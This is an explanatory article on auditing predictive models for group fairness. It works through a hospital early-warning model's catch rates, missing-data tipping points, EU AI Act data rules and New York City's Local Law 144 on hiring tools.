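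Suppose that staff treat flagged patients early and prevent some of them from deteriorating. These patients no longer count as cases. If early treatment works for half of the flagged patients in group A but only a fifth of those in group B, perhaps because staff reach group B later, the records look like this:

| | Would have deteriorated | Flagged | Prevented | Recorded cases | Recorded cases that the model flagged |
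|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 98,000 | 78,400 | 39,200 | 58,800 | 39,200 (66.7%) |
| Group B | 2,000 | 1,500 | 300 | 1,700 | 1,200 (70.6%) |

The model now seems to work about four points better for group B, because its flags helped group A more. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, the new version would learn to rate patients like those the old one flagged as fairly low-risk, and might stop flagging some of them. A model can also affect who comes to the hospital. If people in group B hear about missed cases and go elsewhere, the next audit will include fewer of them, and those who still come may not be typical of the group.

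A hospital can avoid this problem at first by running the model silently, recording its flags without showing them to staff. Patients then receive their usual care, and the auditor can compare the flags with what happened. The hospital could later introduce the flags ward by ward in random order and compare how many patients in each group deteriorate in wards with and without them. This measures how much the flags help each group, which a catch rate calculated from records made after staff see the flags cannot do.

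### Measuring again where the model is used

The most direct way to find out whether a gap has carried over is to measure it in the new place and keep measuring it. *KAISEN* notes that gaps can widen after deployment as patients and record-keeping change, and that evaluations rarely track them. Within a year, an auditor who ran the model silently at the second hospital, without using its output in care, could check the predicted rate of 69%. Separate rates for each age band would help explain a result that differed from the prediction. If the model still caught 65% of group B's older cases, the age mix would account for the larger gap. If it caught 55%, the hospital would have reason to inspect its monitors.

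How often to measure depends on how quickly cases accumulate. Suppose group B in the original network ages, and the model's catch rate for the group falls from 75% to 69%. With about 500 group B cases a quarter, comparing the quarter before the change with the quarter after it would detect the fall slightly more than half the time. Comparing the full year before with the full year after, at 2,000 cases each, would detect it about 99% of the time, but during the second year the model would miss about 120 more group B patients than in the first.

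## What a fairness audit can claim

"The model catches a share of cases five percentage points lower in group B than in group A" can mean four things, depending on which people it refers to. Suppose that group A's records are complete, but only 1,400 of group B's 2,000 cases have records in the network. The other 600 patients deteriorated at hospitals outside the network, which have disclosed only the number of cases. The auditor draws 1,000 recorded cases at random from each group and finds that the model caught 800 in group A and 750 in group B.

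| Where the gap is | What the auditor could write | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| In the records examined | The model caught 800 of 1,000 cases in group A and 750 of 1,000 in group B. | The correct group, outcome and model output for each record |
| In the population sampled | Among patients with records in the network, the gap is five points, give or take three. | All of the above, plus a random draw, data on nearly everyone drawn, and enough cases |
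| In the target population, under stated assumptions | Among all the network's patients, the gap is five points if the model caught the 600 others at the same rate. | All of the above, plus the number of missing cases and a reason to believe the assumption |
| In the target population, under any plausible departure from the assumptions | The model serves group B worse unless it caught about 92% or more of the 600. | All of the above, plus an argument that such a high rate is implausible |

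The weakest claim is still useful because it identifies 250 group B patients whom the model missed, so the hospital can investigate what happened to them. Singh and colleagues advise auditors who cannot randomly sample the target population to state their findings for the population they did sample, as the claim in the second row does.

Whichever claim the auditor makes, the report should give both catch rates as well as the gap, because a gap can shrink when a model gets worse for everyone. In the experiments in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, setting a separate cutoff for each group, a common way of equalising error rates, lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points in both the whole population and the worst-served subgroup.

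### How wrong the assumption would have to be

The 92% in the last row comes from a tipping-point analysis. Statisticians use this method in drug trials when some patients drop out before anyone can measure their outcomes. The analyst calculates how different the missing people would have to be to overturn the result, then judges whether they could be that different.

Suppose the auditor checks all the records and the rates stay at 80% and 75%. The model has then caught 1,050 of group B's 1,400 recorded cases. To match group A's 80%, it would have to have caught 1,600 of all 2,000, so it would need 550 of the 600 missing ones, or 91.7%. In general,

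$$\text{rate needed among missing cases} = \text{known rate} + \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{share of cases missing}}$$

which here is 75% plus 5/0.3 points. The answer depends heavily on how much is missing:

| Share of group B's cases with records | Catch rate among the rest that would close the gap |
|---|---|
| 90% | None (it would have to exceed 100%) |
| 80% | 100% |
| 70% | 92% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 30% | 82% |

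The arithmetic cannot show whether 92% is plausible, so the auditor has to argue the point. The auditor could start with the best rate observed in group B, which is 85% for patients under 75. If the model did as well for all 600 missing patients, group B's overall rate would be 78% and a gap of two points would remain.

The auditor can also ask why patients are missing. The gap would vanish only if the network had lost 550 of the 1,600 patients the model caught (34%) but 50 of the 400 it missed (12.5%). That seems unlikely if a flag leads staff to watch a patient more closely and keep them in the hospital. But if the network transfers flagged patients to a specialist hospital elsewhere, it is quite believable that the model caught 92% of the missing patients, and the auditor shouldn't make the strongest claim.

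Tracing some of the missing patients is better still. The auditor could pick 60 of the 600 at random and ask the other hospitals for their names. If the model had caught 92% of the 600, it would have caught about 55 of these 60. If it caught only 45, the 95% interval for the share caught among all 600 runs from 64% to 86%, which excludes 92%.

Two things make the result less secure. With 30% of group A's cases also missing, the gap would vanish if the model's rate among missing patients were about 12 points higher in group B than in group A, and neither rate would have to be unusual. If the claim is about future patients, chance also matters, and the 95% interval for the gap would begin to include zero once the rate among the 600 reached about 86%.

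Errors can also combine. If the rate among the missing is 85%, a gap of two points remains, and a modest error in recording outcomes could erase it. "Any plausible departure" therefore has to cover the assumptions together. Experts may disagree about what is plausible. The auditor can limit this problem by choosing the plausible range before calculating the tipping point and publishing both, so that readers who disagree can draw their own conclusions.

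### European rules on representative data

Laws that require checks for bias mostly demand less than this. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants and AI in some medical devices. Article 10, in the current text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), requires the data used to train and test these systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for their intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom customers will use the system. The system's developer, called the provider, must examine the data for possible biases, state its assumptions about what the data represent, and identify gaps that prevent compliance.

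The Act doesn't define "sufficiently representative". It sensibly ties the phrase to a purpose, and the duty to set out assumptions points towards the third claim. But Article 10 doesn't specify a measure of bias, sample size or margin of error, or require any analysis of what would happen if the assumptions were false. Article 13 requires a system's instructions to give its performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate".

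Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. In the meantime, Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, offers a non-binding *Data and data governance guideline*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, and one reason the EU gave was that the standards were late. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

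The Omnibus also changed the rules on sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health. Article 10(5) let only the provider of a high-risk system, the company that made it, use such data to look for bias. The Omnibus replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. A European hospital that uses another company's model could therefore rely on Article 4a to compare the model's catch rates by ethnicity.

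The hospital would have to show that the processing was strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy.
- Only authorised people have access, and the hospital documents it.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The hospital deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
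- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Two of these conditions could make auditing harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would keep ethnicity data from an outside auditor, who would have to send the hospital a method and receive only totals. The deletion rule could prevent an auditor from rechecking the same patients later, although gaps can change from year to year. The article also states that it does not oblige these newly covered organisations to look for bias. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, raises the opposite concern, that the Omnibus weakens or complicates safeguards on sensitive data. Both concerns can be justified, since a rule may expose more people's data without making audits much easier.

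### Representative training data is no substitute for an audit

Borza and colleagues found that more representative training data rarely gave fairer models, and often gave less fair ones. They tested this on six datasets, including records of law students, borrowers and intensive-care patients. They used "representative" to mean only that each group's share of the data matched a target.

They explain this with a simple case in which a model has one input. The expected difference between the groups' error rates is

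$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\left(\frac{\sigma_B}{\sqrt{n_B}} - \frac{\sigma_A}{\sqrt{n_A}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of training records from a group and $\sigma$ measures how noisy the group's outcomes are, meaning how loosely they follow from the input. The difference is zero when $n_B/n_A = \sigma_B^2/\sigma_A^2$. If group B's outcomes are twice as noisy as group A's, the model needs four times as many records from group B, so group B should make up 80% of the training data. A training set that matched the hospital network would have 2%.

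The results on real data were less consistent. In census data on income, changing the groups' shares made little difference except near 0% or 100%, while a more complex model narrowed the gap in catch rates between men and women. In the intensive-care data, the researchers also tried to reach a target mix by choosing which hospitals to take records from. When they split patients by ethnicity or by gender, raising a group's share this way beyond its share of the test data made the model worse for every group, presumably because choosing different hospitals also changed other things about the data.

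Representation can still matter a great deal. Borza and colleagues cite the Framingham Heart Study, whose original participants were nearly all white. Risk scores based on it were inaccurate for other groups, and researchers fixed this by re-estimating the scores from more diverse data. A developer cannot tell from a group's share of the data alone whether a model will be accurate for that group, and has to test the finished model on each group.

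### New York's rule on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the finished tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The main result is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8.

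| | EU AI Act, Article 10 | New York City, Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Data for high-risk systems in many fields | Hiring and promotion tools |
| What the auditor or provider checks | Possible biases and gaps in the data | Selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity |
| Required measure | None specified | Impact ratio |
| Starts to apply | December 2027 or August 2028 | July 2023 |

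The New York audit supports only the weakest of the four claims. It describes the applicants in the data, and the law requires no margin of error. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that these "bias audits" measure one kind of bias, against groups defined by race and gender. Impact ratios, like a bank's approval rates, don't show whether the tool rejects more good candidates from one group than from another.

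The city's rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, but the auditor must then justify the omission and publish the category's number of applicants and its selection rate. These figures are useful because a reader can calculate a margin of error from them. But a percentage is the wrong way to decide which groups are too small. If group B made up 1.9% of the hospital network's patients, an auditor following this rule could leave out the ratio for 19,000 people, while an employer with 200 applicants would have to publish one for a group of six.

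Enforcement of Local Law 144 has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces it. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. The department accepted most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still cited the audit as a key development.

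According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. The published audits are therefore a self-selected sample of hiring tools. If employers with poor results are less willing to publish them, the average published impact ratio will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

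### The data auditors can obtain

Access to data often limits which claims an auditor can make. Singh and colleagues note that developers may refuse to share data with outside auditors, who then have to run surveys, buy data or pay to query the model. In some fields, public data allow an audit without the developer's help. Lenders must publish certain data by law, and researchers have tested face-analysis programs on public photographs of members of parliament. But members of parliament do not represent the range of people whose faces a program will analyse.

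Employers have their own records, but these can be incomplete too. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe their work at Eticas, an auditing company. They collected and analysed audits under Local Law 144 and built software to help employers comply. The problems they identified include the law's data requirements, the demographic groups it covers and the reliability of the data.

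Applicants may also decline to state their race or sex. New York audits must count the people whose category is unknown, and readers can use this count to judge how fragile a result is. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and all the men but only 600 of the women state their sex. The tool selects 50% of the men and 240 of those 600 women, or 40%, which gives a ratio of 0.8. If it also selected 260 of the other 400 women (65%), it selected half of all the women and there is no gap. A reader who knows only the ratio cannot make this calculation.

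### Reporting a subgroup the audit cannot settle

Many audits will include subgroups for which even the claim about the population sampled is out of reach. At the clinic with 100 group B cases a year, for example, the model could be anywhere from 14 points worse for group B than for group A to four points better. Instead of "no significant disparity", the auditor could write:

The audit did not resolve whether the model catches a smaller share of cases in this group than in group A. The model caught 75 of this group's 100 cases, compared with 80% in group A, but the audit was likely to detect only a gap of 13 points or more. Detecting a five-point gap would take about 590 cases, or six years of records at this clinic.

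The hospital could wait, combine this clinic's data with data from similar clinics (and say so), or monitor the clinic more closely in the meantime.

A fixed pass mark hides how much a small group's result depends on chance. American employment law often uses the four-fifths rule, which treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* cites evidence that this rule can both miss real disparities and produce false ones. Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants, regardless of group. In a group of ten, it will select three or fewer about 17% of the time, and so fail the test by chance. If its true selection rate for the group is only 35%, it will still pass about 49% of the time, despite a real disparity.

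Auditors should also be careful about naming the worst-served subgroup. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* compared audits that had complete group labels and differed only in their random seed, which determined which records the researchers sampled and how the program ran. The worst-served subgroup changed in about 58% of these baseline comparisons. The paper recommends publishing such a baseline next to the result. It also leaves out subgroups with fewer than 25 people in the test data. A minimum count makes more sense than a minimum percentage, but in the hospital it should count only patients who deteriorate, since a group of 25 patients would include just two or three of them.

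### Evidence about how the model decides

When a subgroup is too small for its catch rate to be informative, an auditor can still examine how the model reaches its decisions. Suppose the clinic's monitors send readings every four hours, while monitors elsewhere send them every hour. Engineers delete three out of four readings from other clinics' records and find that the model then misses many cases. This evidence would make a gap at the clinic much more likely, though it would not show how large the gap is. The hospital would then have good reason to replace the monitors without waiting six years for more cases.

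Another approach is to give a model pairs of cases that are identical except for a sign of group membership. *AgentFairBench* (2026) does this for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as screening job applicants or deciding on loans, using invented profiles with names associated with different groups. An auditor can create as many profiles as needed, even for groups that are small in the population. The paper describes the benchmark as a check to run before deployment rather than a compliance audit, because a compliance audit needs a company's real applicants.

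One of its measures is whether an agent asks for extra evidence about people from some groups more often than others. Current audits of hiring tools do not examine this. Whether any particular model does it is an open question, but uneven requests could distort an ordinary audit. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. An agent asks 100 people in group A and 300 in group B for more documents, and half of those it asks give up. It then approves half of the remaining applicants in each group. An auditor who looks only at completed applications sees an approval rate of 50% in both groups. Among everyone who applied, the rates are 47.5% for group A and 42.5% for group B.

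Paired tests can miss disparities too. The hospital's model might give identical results for two records that differ only in the patient's group, but still catch fewer cases in group B because the sensor its patients wear is less accurate on dark skin. The test would miss this error because both records contain the same sensor readings.
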